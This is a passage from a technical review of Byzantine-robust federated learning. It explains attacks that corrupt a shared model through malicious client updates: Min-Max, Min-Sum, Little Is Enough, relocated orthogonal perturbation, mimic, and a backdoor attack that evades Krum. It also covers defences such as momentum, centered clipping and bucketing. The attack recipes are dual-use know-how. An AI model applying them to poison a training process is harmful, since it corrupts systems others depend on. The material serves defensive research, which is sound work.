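- Min-Sum: the sum of squared distances from u to the honest updates must not exceed the largest such sum for an honest update, Σ_i ‖u − v_i‖² ≤ max_i Σ_j ‖v_i − v_j‖².

The attacker tries a value of c, checks the constraint, and raises or lowers c in ever smaller steps. It doesn't need to know the server's rule. If it can't see the honest updates, it uses updates computed from its own workers' data instead.

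The Min-Sum constraint reduces to ‖u − v̄‖ ≤ max_i ‖v_i − v̄‖, because for any vector u and h honest updates v_i with average v̄, Σ_i ‖u − v_i‖² equals h‖u − v̄‖² plus a constant that doesn't depend on u. The malicious update may therefore be as far from the honest average as the furthest honest update is.

With independent noise in many dimensions, Min-Sum allows a shift of about σ√d, and the distances calculated earlier give the same limit for Min-Max. Both attacks therefore correspond to z ≈ 1. The limits differ when honest updates scatter less evenly. For example, if the two furthest updates lie on opposite sides of the average, Min-Max can allow a shift √3 ≈ 1.7 times as long as Min-Sum.

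Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested three directions: against the honest average, against its sign in each coordinate (−1 where the average is positive, +1 where it is negative), and −σ_j in each coordinate, which Little Is Enough uses. They chose the last for CIFAR-10 because it did the most damage under every rule they compared except Krum. In an attack tailored to Multi-Krum, it reduced accuracy by 36.8 percentage points, compared with 16.3 for the sign direction and 14.2 for the direction against the average. A negative inner product can therefore do harm, but it is not always the most effective way to do so within a given distance.

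Moving straight against the average can even help the server. If c is smaller than ‖v̄‖, the malicious update is a shortened version of the honest average, with less noise than any single honest update. This probably explains why perturbing in this direction raised accuracy by 4.7 points on MNIST under Krum, which would otherwise have selected one noisy update.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and MNIST

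The main experiments used i.i.d. data and made 20% of the clients malicious. The CIFAR-10 experiments trained AlexNet, a convolutional network, across 50 clients, while the MNIST experiments trained a network with one hidden layer across 100. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when the attackers saw only the data of the clients they controlled and didn't know the aggregation rule.

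| Dataset and rule | Accuracy without attack | Little Is Enough | Min-Max | Min-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Krum | 53.5% | 18.1 | 13.7 | 30.2 |
| CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum | 67.6% | 19.7 | 31.7 | 30.4 |
| CIFAR-10, Bulyan | 66.9% | 30.0 | 40.6 | 41.1 |
| CIFAR-10, trimmed mean | 67.7% | 19.4 | 38.7 | 27.9 |
| CIFAR-10, median | 65.5% | 19.7 | 34.1 | 39.5 |
| MNIST, Krum | 88.6% | 9.4 | 0.7 | 25.3 |
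| MNIST, Multi-Krum | 96.1% | 3.3 | 15.0 | 12.6 |
| MNIST, Bulyan | 95.4% | 6.7 | 5.1 | 7.7 |
| MNIST, trimmed mean | 96.2% | 5.1 | 8.9 | 8.5 |
| MNIST, median | 93.2% | 1.8 | 3.4 | 2.0 |

In every row, Min-Max, Min-Sum or both did more damage than Little Is Enough. On CIFAR-10 all three attacks used the same direction, so the advantage there comes from the size of the perturbation. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr calculated z for Little Is Enough from the numbers of clients and attackers. With 10 attackers among 50 clients, this gives 0.25 or 0.47, depending on the version of the formula, while Min-Max and Min-Sum allow about 1 in the idealised calculation. The comparison is therefore better evidence that the formula for z is too cautious than that the idea behind Little Is Enough is weak. Baruch and colleagues had tested that idea on CIFAR-10 at z = 1.

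Min-Sum did much better than Min-Max under Krum. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr explain that Min-Max searches a larger region, so it finds updates that Krum can reject. The scores support this, because with 20 attackers among 100 clients, Krum selects the malicious update only up to z = 1.28. It would therefore select a shift near 1 but not one of 1.7.

Small differences in the table are unreliable because each figure is an average of only three runs. Under Multi-Krum, Min-Max reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 27.8 points when the attackers could read the honest updates, less than the 31.7 points when they couldn't. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute such reversals to random variation between runs.

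An attacker who knows the aggregation rule can choose c to suit it. On CIFAR-10 with Krum, this lowered accuracy by 43.1 points, to the level of random guessing, even without access to the honest updates. Accuracy still fell by more than 43 points when only 5% of the clients were malicious.

### The FedReview objection

*FedReview* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) found Min-Max ineffective in a more typical federated setting, even when the server used no defence. There were 100 clients, 20% of them malicious, and the server selected 10 in each round. Each selected client trained for five passes over its own data before sending its update. The datasets were Purchase-100 (shopping records in 100 classes) and EMNIST (handwritten characters).

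Their explanation starts with a perturbation of length c pointing directly opposite the honest average v̄. The malicious update is then −(c/‖v̄‖ − 1)·v̄, which is inner-product manipulation with ε = c/‖v̄‖ − 1. On Purchase-100, ε moved between −1 and 2 during training. When it is negative, the malicious clients send a shortened version of the honest average. Even at ε = 2, plain averaging with 20% malicious clients leaves 0.8 − 0.2 · 2 = 0.4 of the honest step.

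Zheng and colleagues then set ε themselves. Their results on Purchase-100 under plain averaging follow the same arithmetic:

| ε | Remaining share of the honest step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| no attack | 100% | 85.5% |
| 3 | 20% | 62.3% |
| 4 | 0% | 18.4% |
| 5 | −20% | 0.4% |

The shares are averages, since the number of malicious clients among the ten varies from round to round.

The main difference from the 2021 experiments is the length of local training. Min-Max sets c according to how much honest clients disagree. If a client takes K local steps with a steady gradient and fresh samples, the part of the update that all clients share grows by a factor of K, while the noise grows only by √K. On Purchase-100, each client had 500 records and used batches of 32, so five passes took about 80 steps. Relative to the honest update, the permitted shift could then be up to √80 ≈ 9 times smaller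 than after a single step. The actual factor must be lower, because the clients reused the same records and their gradients changed during training.

The part of the objection about the missing defence is weaker than it seems. The 2021 comparison didn't include plain averaging, which often dilutes a small shift better than a robust rule does. Zheng and colleagues reported Min-Max results only for plain averaging, so their experiment doesn't show that Krum or the trimmed mean would have withstood the attack in the same setting.

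Other federated experiments did find damage. *FedGraM* tested the Min-Max attack against the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10, with heterogeneous data and 500 clients, a tenth of them sampled per round. Accuracy was 70.7% with 5% malicious clients and 50.8% with 15%. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) reports that Min-Max reduced accuracy under plain averaging by 17.7 points on MNIST and 22.1 on CIFAR-10. It describes a client's update as a single gradient step, which would fit the explanation based on local training. An experiment that varied only the number of local steps would test that explanation directly.

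### Attackers who don't collude or who anticipate Krum

All the attacks above require malicious clients to agree on one vector. Mouri and colleagues consider this unrealistic on a large scale, because an attacker who controlled a fifth of a million phones would have to keep 200,000 devices in constant contact. In their attack, each compromised client works alone. It computes an honest update from its own data and shifts it in a harmful direction. It estimates a plausible size for the shift from how much the shared model changed in earlier rounds.

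Malicious clients don't need to communicate, because their honest updates all contain the same gradient and reversing them pushes the model in a common direction. Without coordination, they can't support one another by sending identical copies, but they can still move into the empty centre of the honest updates. Suppose each sends −a times its own honest update, with a between 0 and 1, which also shrinks the noise. If the gradient is small compared with the noise and a = 0.5, the squared distance from a malicious update is about 1.25σ²d to an honest update and 0.5σ²d to another malicious one, compared with 2σ²d between two honest updates.

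With 20% malicious clients, the stronger version of the attack lowered accuracy on MNIST by 81.4 points under plain averaging, but by only 12 to 15 points under the median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy by 76.5 points under plain averaging and by 21.9 to 51.2 points under the other three rules. These losses look larger than the 2021 ones partly because Mouri and colleagues average accuracy over the last tenth of training, whereas Shejwalkar and Houmansadr report the accuracy of the best model from the whole run.

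*Bypassing Krum* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) studies attackers who know that the server uses Krum or Multi-Krum but can't see the honest updates. The attackers train several clean models on their own data, use them to estimate where Krum's scores will be lowest, and adjust the malicious update to lie there. They want to plant a backdoor while keeping overall accuracy high. With three malicious clients among ten in each round, the most Krum allows, the backdoor worked under Krum on every input that carried its trigger, compared with 7.9% when the attackers only enlarged their updates. Keeping the honest updates secret therefore doesn't protect Krum from attackers whose own data resemble everyone else's.

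## Small shifts that add up over many rounds

The calculations so far concern a single round, but training takes thousands. Errors from honest participants vary from round to round and largely cancel, while a malicious shift that keeps its direction accumulates.

In the earlier example, 10 of the 51 workers are malicious with z = 1, and the server uses the plain average. In each coordinate, the attackers shift the average by 0.20σ per round, while the honest workers' noise adds a random error of about 0.13σ. Over T rounds, the shifts add up to 0.20σ · T, but the random errors add up to only about 0.13σ · √T. With each figure multiplied by the learning rate, the totals are 20σ and 1.3σ after 100 rounds, and 2,000σ and 13σ after 10,000 rounds.

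### How far a constant shift moves the model

The model doesn't drift forever, because the gradient pulls it back. Consider a model with one parameter x and the loss (a/2)(x − x*)², where x* is the optimum and a is the curvature, which measures how steeply the loss rises on either side. The gradient is a(x − x*). If the attackers add a constant b to the aggregated gradient, the server's step becomes

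x_{t+1} = x_t − γ · (a(x_t − x*) + b).

The parameter settles where the gradient offsets the shift, at a distance b/a from the optimum. The excess loss there is (a/2)(b/a)² = b²/(2a). The parameter covers nearly two thirds of the distance to this point in about 1/(γa) rounds.

The table uses b = 0.20, σ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1.

| Curvature a | Distance from the optimum | Excess loss from the shift | Excess loss from honest noise | Rounds to cover nearly two thirds of the way |
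|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.0004 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 2 | 0.0004 | 1,000 |

The shift does the most harm where the loss is nearly flat, though the harm takes longer to build up there. Dividing the learning rate γ by ten divides the loss from honest noise by about ten, but it doesn't reduce the loss from the shift, b²/(2a), which doesn't depend on γ. The loss from the shift also grows with the square of its size, so Krum, which passes on the whole 1.00σ, causes 25 times the excess loss of the plain average. A neural network's loss is not quadratic, so these formulas stop applying once the model has moved far.

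Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, tested the effect of accumulation directly. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with the trimmed mean and ran two versions of the Little Is Enough attack, the usual one and one in which the attackers reversed the sign of the shift every round. The shifts were the same size in both versions, but training converged normally when the signs alternated. This is consistent with the quadratic example, where alternating shifts only make the parameter swing about 0.01 to either side of the optimum.

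The usual attack keeps its direction from round to round without the attackers trying, because the spreads σ_j change slowly. Over 6,250 rounds, the cosine between consecutive shifts averaged 0.94. Some of this alignment is automatic because σ_j is positive in every coordinate, so the experiment with alternating signs is stronger evidence.

A robust rule's bias accumulates in the same way, even when nobody attacks. If honest values are exponentially distributed, a server that uses the median adds the 0.31σ error mentioned earlier in every round. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) showed a similar failure with 16 honest workers on a version of MNIST in which each class had half as many images as the one before. With the median, the geometric median or Krum, accuracy never exceeded 75%, the share of the two largest classes. Accuracy with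 the trimmed mean was not limited in this way. The workers used mini-batches of a single image, which makes the noise unusually uneven.

### Why the server must remember who sent what

The updates a server receives can be arranged in a grid with one row per round and one column per worker. Karimireddy and colleagues call an algorithm permutation-invariant if its output stays the same when the entries within each row are shuffled, with a different shuffle for every row. Any rule that uses only the current round's updates is permutation-invariant, including the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median, Krum and Bulyan. A rule that also uses the server's own past outputs, but no other history, is permutation-invariant too, because it still doesn't track which worker sent which update.

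Their lower bound concerns strongly convex problems, in which the curvature is at least some positive number a in every direction. These are the easiest problems in optimisation. For every permutation-invariant algorithm there is such a problem on which the expected excess loss is at least of order

δσ²/a,

where δ is the Byzantine share and σ² limits the variance of an honest gradient. Training for longer doesn't remove this error.

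The proof constructs two problems that look identical to the server. Suppose up to 48 of 240 workers may be Byzantine, so δ = 0.2.

- In one problem, all workers are honest and their gradients are noisy. A worker usually sends ax, but with probability 1/30 it sends a value 5.5σ lower. The average gradient is ax − 0.18σ, so the optimum is at 0.18σ/a.
- In the other problem, the honest workers have no noise and always send ax, so the optimum is at 0. In each round, some of the 48 Byzantine workers send the value that is 5.5σ lower. They draw their number from the distribution that the first problem would produce, which averages eight.

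Either way, the server receives about eight low values and 232 ordinary ones per round. If it cannot use the senders' identities, it must give the same answer to both problems, and that answer is wrong for at least one of them. Karimireddy and colleagues give the error as about δσ²/(6a). A server that always chose the midpoint between the two optima would reduce it to δσ²/(48a), which differs only in the constant.

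A server that records which worker sent each value can soon distinguish the two problems. After 60 rounds, each of the 240 honest workers in the first problem has sent a low value about twice. In the second, 48 workers have each sent a low value about ten times, and the other 192 have never sent one.

The theorem proves that no permutation-invariant rule can be right for every kind of honest noise, but it doesn't analyse the Little Is Enough attack itself. The low values in the proof are large outliers, not small shifts. The median would ignore them, which is right in the second problem and wrong in the first. The theorem also requires at least 4(1 + ln t) Byzantine workers for t rounds, which is 39 for 6,250 rounds, so it doesn't formally cover experiments with 25 workers.

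### Why the Byzantine workers must stay the same

A worker's history is informative only if the same workers remain Byzantine throughout. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if the attacker can take over a different set of workers in each round, the lower bound applies to every algorithm, even those that use information from earlier rounds. Chen and colleagues' attacker, described at the start, can do this. An attacker could get the same effect by rejoining under new names, and Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance to prevent this.

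Federated learning is also harder to defend because the server receives updates from only some clients in each round. A phone that takes part once has no history, and the sample may contain a malicious majority by chance. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server samples 10 per round, this happens about once in 250 rounds. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) describes an attack for such rounds. The malicious majority sends the difference between the initial model and the current one, which pushes the model back towards its starting point. No robust rule tested in the paper withstood the attack unless the server also limited the length of the updates.

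Few methods before 2021 kept a record of each worker. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* describes one that did, called Safeguard. It expels workers whose past updates look suspicious, but it applies each update before it checks the worker that sent it. When Karimireddy and colleagues had 4 of 10 workers send random vectors with a standard deviation of 10^8, a single round was enough to ruin the model under Safeguard.

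### What worker momentum changes

With worker momentum, each honest worker i sends a running average of its gradients,

m_{t,i} = (1 − β) · g_{t,i} + β · m_{t−1,i},

where g_{t,i} is its latest gradient and β, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old gradients fade. The average reaches back about 1/(1 − β) rounds. The server doesn't have to store anything, because each worker's message already contains its history.

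If a worker's errors are independent from round to round, the variance of its running average settles at (1 − β)²(1 + β² + β⁴ + …) = (1 − β)/(1 + β) times the variance of a single gradient.

| β | Rounds averaged, roughly | Variance left | Spread left | A shift of 1σ, in units of the new spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1.00σ | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.3% | 0.23σ | 4.4 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.5% | 0.07σ | 14.1 |

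Averaging reduces the honest workers' noise but not a constant shift, so at β = 0.9 an attacker who still shifts by 1σ stands out more than four times as much as before.

Attackers can respond by shrinking the shift to match the new spread. The update is then as hard to detect as before, because the earlier limits on z are relative to the honest spread, and Krum still selects the malicious update up to the same z. But momentum limits the damage an undetected attacker can do, because the shift b is now 4.4 times smaller and the excess loss b²/(2a) is 19 times smaller. At β = 0.99, the excess loss is 199 times smaller.

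Applying momentum at the server instead doesn't have this effect. The server averages its outputs over several rounds only after the aggregation rule has failed to filter out the shift, and averaging doesn't remove a constant shift.

Too much momentum makes the running average lag behind the true gradient. An average over 100 rounds includes gradients computed at earlier parameters, so the learning rate must be low enough for the model to change little over those rounds.

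### Centered clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues combined worker momentum with a new aggregation rule, centered clipping. The server starts from a reference point v, usually its own output from the previous round, and computes

v_new = v + (1/n) · Σ (m_i − v) · min(1, τ/‖m_i − v‖).

Centered clipping moves any update farther than τ from a reference point v straight toward v until it is τ away. It then averages all n updates, so a single worker can move the result by at most τ/n. The rule discards no updates, and it takes much less computation than Krum because it needs no pairwise distances.

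With the seven values from the first example, v = 1.0 and τ = 1, the server clips −20 to 0 and leaves the six honest values alone, so the result is 6/7 = 0.86. If the Byzantine worker sends 0.3 instead, the server doesn't clip anything and outputs the plain average, 0.90. Centered clipping with a large radius therefore treats small shifts exactly as plain averaging does. This is better than the rules that enlarge such shifts by trimming honest values, but the clipping does nothing to reduce them.

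A tight clipping radius can also increase the effect of a small shift. Suppose the radius is τ, noise puts the honest updates 5τ from the reference point, and the malicious update is only τ away. The server shrinks each honest update's distance from the reference point to a fifth and leaves the malicious update unchanged, so the shift becomes five times as large relative to the honest gradient.

The guarantee for centered clipping holds if at most a tenth of the workers are Byzantine. Let ρ² be an upper limit on the average squared distance between two honest updates. After l repetitions of the clipping step within one round, the expected squared distance between the output and the honest average is at most

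(9.7δ)^l · 3B² + 4000δρ²,

where B² is the expected squared distance at the start. The first term fades with repetition, but at δ = 0.1 the second is 400ρ², so the guarantee allows an error 20 times as large as the typical distance between honest updates. An intermediate result in the proof is better. If the reference point starts within ρ of the true mean, a single step leaves a squared error of at most 30δρ². Karimireddy and colleagues say that they did not try to optimise the constants.

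Together with worker momentum, any rule with an error of at most cδρ² allows training to converge. Apart from constants, the average squared gradient over T rounds is at most

√((σ²/T) · (1/n + δ)),

which goes to zero as T grows. This is the improvement over permutation-invariant algorithms, whose error never disappears. The constants matter, however. With c = 4000, 25 workers and δ = 0.1, the full theorem requires more than 10,000 times as many rounds as it would without attackers.

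### Tests on CIFAR-10

Karimireddy and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with 25 workers, mini-batches of 32 images, and momentum β of 0, 0.9 or 0.99. They compared five aggregation rules under four attacks and ran each experiment at least twice. Without momentum, every rule, including centered clipping, lost considerable accuracy under the Little Is Enough attack. Momentum generally helped all five, and centered clipping with momentum came very close to the accuracy without an attack. They plotted the results but did not state the accuracies as numbers.

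It is unclear how strong the Little Is Enough attack was, because the main text and the appendix disagree on the number of Byzantine workers. The main text gives 11 for inner-product manipulation and 5 for the other attacks, while the appendix gives 11 for all attacks and z ≈ 1.06. The appendix is at least self-consistent, since the corrected formula gives z ≈ 1.07 for 11 Byzantine workers and 0.25 for 5.

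Özfatura and colleagues repeated the experiment with almost the same settings and 5 malicious clients, and published the accuracies. These are the results under Little Is Enough with i.i.d. data:

| Aggregation rule | β = 0 | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centered clipping, τ = 1 | 36.9% | 80.1% | 84.6% |
| Trimmed mean, extremes discarded | 49.6% | 71.8% | 82.9% |
| Geometric median | 31.9% | 32.3% | 72.3% |

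Without an attack, accuracy is about 87%. This follows from the results for a single attacker, where the formula gives z = 0 and the malicious client sends the honest average. High momentum therefore recovers most of the loss under all three rules, though the geometric median needs β = 0.99, and its result at β = 0.9 varied widely between runs.

Without momentum, three attackers among 25 clients reduced accuracy to 53.8%. The formula gives z = 0.11 for this case, which would move the trimmed mean by only about 0.02σ per round. In Baruch and colleagues' experiments, halving the accuracy on CIFAR-10 took a shift of 0.5σ by every worker. Either ResNet-20 is far more sensitive than their small network, or the attackers used a larger z than the formula gives.

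### An attack designed for centered clipping

Özfatura and colleagues argue that these results give a false sense of security, because the attacks were not designed for centered clipping. Little Is Enough starts from the current honest average, while the server measures distances from its previous output, so the attacker wastes part of the allowed distance on the gap between the two. Clipping also doesn't check angles, so an attacker who stays within the radius can choose any direction.

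Their attack, relocated orthogonal perturbation, exploits both weaknesses. In each round:

1. The attackers recover the server's previous output v from the last two models, v = (x_{t−1} − x_t)/γ.
2. They take the vector with 1 in every coordinate and remove the part that points along a mixture of v (90%) and the current honest average (10%).
3. They rescale what is left to length 1 and add it to v. Every malicious client sends the result.

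The malicious update is exactly 1 away from the reference point, so a server with a clipping threshold of τ = 1 doesn't shorten it. Its direction hardly changes between rounds, so the shifts accumulate. Each successful attack also moves the server's output, which becomes the reference point for the next round. Momentum even helps the attackers, because it makes the reference point change more slowly.

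An angle check against the previous output would favour the malicious updates over the honest ones. At β = 0.99 and τ = 1, the malicious updates had an average cosine of 0.27 with the reference point, while the average of the honest updates had a cosine of only 0.04.

The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 with i.i.d. data, centered clipping, τ = 1 and β = 0.99.

| Malicious clients among 25 | Little Is Enough | Relocated orthogonal perturbation |
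|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 85.1% |
| 2 | 86.8% | 79.6% |
| 3 | 85.9% | 65.9% |
| 5 | 84.6% | 48.9% |
| 7 | 80.0% | 45.8% |
| 10 | 56.7% | 32.1% |
| 12 | 40.0% | 25.0% |

These settings are a fair test of the original proposal. Karimireddy and colleagues used τ = 100 for a version of momentum without the factor 1 − β, which corresponds to τ = 1 here. Their guarantee covers at most two attackers among 25, and with two the new attack lowered accuracy by only about 7 points. The large losses occur with more attackers, including the five that both papers used. With 12 attackers, even the old attack more than halved the accuracy, so momentum is not a sufficient defence when nearly half the clients are malicious.

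The new attack also worked against the trimmed mean and the geometric median, which don't use a reference point. With five attackers and β = 0.99, accuracy fell to 65.9% with the trimmed mean and 52.6% with the geometric median. The effect was greater on harder data. With centered clipping, a larger network on CIFAR-100 reached 19.2% accuracy under the new attack, compared with 59.0% under Little Is Enough. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, accuracy fell only from about 91% to 83.8%.

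Unlike in Little Is Enough, the perturbation in this attack has a fixed length, so it doesn't shrink when momentum brings the honest updates closer together. That explains some of the attack's strength, but it could also make the malicious updates easier to detect by distance at high β. Özfatura and colleagues did not test Krum, which would be the obvious check. The attack needs little information. A variant that uses only v to choose the direction was also quite effective, and every client can calculate v from the models it receives and the learning rate.

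Their countermeasure, sequential centered clipping, makes the reference point hard to predict. The server sorts the clients by their cosine with its previous output and divides them into clusters. It then forms small groups by drawing one client at random from each cluster, so that similar, possibly colluding clients tend to end up in different groups. It averages the first group, clips that average around the reference point, and uses the result as the reference point for the next group. With β = 0.9, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to the level without an attack. The defence is weaker when several malicious clients land in the same group, which is more likely under Little Is Enough because their cosines vary. The tests reused the earlier attacks and did not include one designed against sequential clipping, which is the kind of attack that defeated centered clipping.

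### Momentum with other aggregation rules

The convergence theory also covers rules other than centered clipping. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, criticise centered clipping because it requires knowing the noise variance in advance and tolerates only about a tenth of the workers being Byzantine. They prove convergence for worker momentum combined with any rule that satisfies a simple condition. For every possible set of n − m honest updates, the rule's output must be no further from their average than λ times the largest distance between any two of them. The trimmed mean, the median, the geometric median and a variant of Krum all satisfy this condition when fewer than half the workers are Byzantine.

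A smaller λ gives a better guarantee, and no rule can have a λ below m/(n − m), which is 0.25 for 5 Byzantine workers among 25. In that case, λ is 0.5 for the brute-force search for the tightest subset, 2.0 for the geometric median, 2.2 for the Krum variant and the trimmed mean, and 5.6 for the coordinate-wise median. The number of rounds needed for a given accuracy grows roughly with λ², so the guarantee for the coordinate-wise median requires about 124 times as many rounds as the guarantee for the brute-force search. These are upper limits, and the rules may differ much less in practice.

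The proof balances two errors, because a higher β brings the honest workers' running averages closer together but moves them further from the current gradient. Farhadkhani and colleagues set β = √(1 − 24γL), where L limits how fast the gradient can change. They lower the learning rate γ as the planned number of rounds grows, so β approaches 1 in longer training. This matters in practice because a fixed β leaves some spread in the honest updates, and attackers can hide a constant shift in it. At β = 0.99, the floor in the quadratic example is still 0.5% of its original height.

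The experiments used 5 Byzantine workers, out of 15 on MNIST and 25 on CIFAR-10. Without momentum, Little Is Enough did serious damage. With a momentum coefficient of β = 0.99, all the rules that satisfy the condition came close to the accuracy reached without an attack. Raising β to 0.99 also protected centered clipping against Little Is Enough, but made it perform much worse when attackers trained on false labels.

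The relocated attack can succeed without contradicting the theorem, which guarantees only that training eventually reaches a point where the gradient is close to zero. That point may be a saddle point, where the loss still falls in some directions, and Farhadkhani and colleagues acknowledge that training can get stuck there. Özfatura and colleagues conclude from the training loss that their attack leads the model to saddle points.

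Later work reduces the noise in honest workers' gradients in other ways. *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Learning via Compressed Momentum Filtering* (2024) lists methods that combine robust aggregation with SAGA or VR-MARINA, two techniques that use earlier gradients to correct each new one. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* applies momentum twice instead. On a simple classification task with 8 Byzantine workers out of 20 and geometric median aggregation, the method's variance was about as low as that of a method based on VR-MARINA, and its training loss fluctuated less under attack.

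*Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) applies worker momentum to Muon, an optimiser that reshapes the momentum of each weight matrix before taking a step. Its Little Is Enough attackers shift by only 0.1 standard deviations of the honest momenta, which the paper describes as mild. Another attack moves each coordinate against the sign of the honest average by 0.1 standard deviations times the square root of the number of honest workers, or 0.5 standard deviations with 25 such workers. This attack is a harder test because the shift is larger and its direction opposes learning.

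## When honest participants differ and attackers are few

Momentum limits an undetected attacker because it averages out random differences between honest workers' gradients. In federated learning, much of the difference between workers isn't random. A client with mostly photographs of dogs computes different gradients from a client with mostly photographs of ships, and the difference persists from round to round. An attacker can hide a shift within these lasting differences as well as within sampling noise.

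Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, measure the two sources separately. The variance σ² describes how much one client's gradient varies around that client's own true gradient. A second quantity, ζ², is the average squared distance between the honest clients' true gradients and the average of those gradients. In any one coordinate, the two variances add up:

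(spread of honest updates)² = (sampling noise)² + (client differences)².

Larger batches and momentum reduce the first term but not the second. Longer local training also averages out sampling noise, which is probably why the Min-Max attackers in *FedReview* could deviate so little. But longer training also lets each client move further towards a model that suits its own data.

### What momentum leaves the attacker

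Suppose the sampling noise in one coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 and the client differences have a standard deviation of 0.5. Without momentum, the honest spread is √(1 + 0.25) ≈ 1.12, so an attacker with z = 1 can shift the coordinate by 1.12.

| Momentum β | Shift at z = 1, i.i.d. data | Shift at z = 1, with client differences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.51 |

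At β = 0.99, the attacker can shift the coordinate about seven times as far as with i.i.d. data. With i.i.d. data, raising β from 0 to 0.99 reduced the excess loss in the quadratic example by a factor of 199. When participants' data differ, the same increase reduces it by a factor of 4.9, and no value of β can reduce it by more than a factor of 5.

This fits the results of Zhang and colleagues on MNIST with one local step, where the Little Is Enough attack did far more damage on heterogeneous data. With several local steps, they found the opposite.

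Heterogeneous data also make it harder for attackers to estimate the honest average from their own clients. With 12 corrupted clients, differences between clients alone put the estimate off by about 0.5/√12 = 0.14. This error doesn't necessarily weaken the attack, because it stays the same each round and so accumulates, as the attackers' shift does.

### An error that no defence can remove

Suppose up to 20 of 100 clients may be Byzantine. Each client has a quadratic loss with curvature a and sends exact gradients. The optimum is at 0 for 80 clients and at D for the other 20.

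The best model is at 0.2D if all 100 clients are honest, and at 0 if the 20 are Byzantine and only pretend to have such data. The server receives the same messages in both cases, and tracking each client over time doesn't help because every client behaves consistently. Whatever model the server chooses is therefore at least 0.1D from the best one in one of the two cases.

For a Byzantine share δ, the distance is δD/2 and the honest clients' differences satisfy ζ² = δ(1 − δ)a²D². The excess loss in the worse case is therefore at least

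(a/2)(δD/2)² = δζ² / (8(1 − δ)a).

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that for any algorithm, there are problems on which the excess loss is at least of order δζ²/a and the squared gradient at least of order δζ², however long training lasts. This limit applies even with worker momentum, which overcame the earlier bound for rules without memory.

Models with enough parameters to fit every honest client's data at once are an exception. The honest gradients then shrink to zero together, which makes a constant shift conspicuous. The theorem for this case requires the average squared distance between the clients' gradients and their average to be at most B² times the squared length of that average, with B² < 1/(60cδ), where the constant c measures the quality of the aggregation rule. With δ = 0.2 and c = 1, B must be below 0.29, so the clients' gradients must typically differ from their average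 by less than a third of its length. Clients with entirely different classes are unlikely to meet this condition. With δ = 0.001, the limit on B rises to 4.1.

### Robust rules can fail without an attacker

Suppose ten honest workers send 1 and eleven send −1. The average is −0.05, but the median, the geometric median and Krum all output −1. These rules pick a value typical of individual workers, but here no worker's value is close to the group's average.

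Karimireddy and colleagues found the same problem with 20 honest workers and no attacker. They used an unbalanced version of MNIST like the one described earlier, but gave the workers different digits. Under the median and the geometric median, the model learned only the most common digits.

They also designed an attack, called mimic, that exploits this weakness. All Byzantine workers copy the update of the same honest worker in every round. The server can't reject the copies for looking unusual, because they are identical to an honest update. With 5 Byzantine workers among 25, plain averaging gives the copied worker's update 6/25 of the weight, instead of the 1/20 it would have among the honest workers alone. This does little harm to plain averaging, but Krum's accuracy on heterogeneous data falls to 37%.

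### Averaging before filtering

Bucketing, the remedy that Karimireddy and colleagues propose, makes the updates more alike before the server filters them:

1. The server shuffles the n updates and divides them into buckets of s updates each.
2. It averages the updates in each bucket.
3. It applies an ordinary robust rule to the bucket averages.

Averaging updates in buckets of size s divides the variance among honest buckets by s. But a single malicious update contaminates its whole bucket, so the share of contaminated buckets can be up to s times the share of malicious workers. With 20% malicious workers, the theory allows buckets of two for the median and the geometric median, but no bucketing for Krum. The experiments used s = 2 for all the rules. The table gives accuracies on heterogeneous versions of MNIST.

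| Aggregation rule | No attacker | No attacker, bucketing | Mimic | Mimic, bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centered clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Bucketing helps the median-based rules most. Centered clipping hardly needs it, because it doesn't discard any updates.

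Karimireddy and colleagues' test against Little Is Enough used 20 honest and 5 Byzantine workers. They sorted the MNIST images by label before splitting them, so each honest worker had about half the examples of a single digit. They plot the accuracies without giving numbers, but report that momentum alone was not enough and that adding bucketing improved almost every aggregation rule under almost every attack.

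*Fixing by Mixing* objects that bucketing depends on the luck of the shuffle. In the earlier example with 10 attackers among 51 workers, buckets of three would give 17 buckets, and the attackers would contaminate a majority of them in about 43% of rounds.

The paper's own method, nearest-neighbour mixing, is deterministic. The server replaces each update with the average of the n − m updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies a robust rule. Without mixing, the proven upper bound on κ* (the ratio of squared error to honest variance) for Krum and the two medians stays above a constant even when there are few attackers. With one attacker among 50 participants, the bound for Krum is 6.1, although no rule can get κ* below 1/48, or about 0.02. Mixing reduces the upper bound to order m/n for all these rules, which matches the lower bound on the final error, apart from constants.

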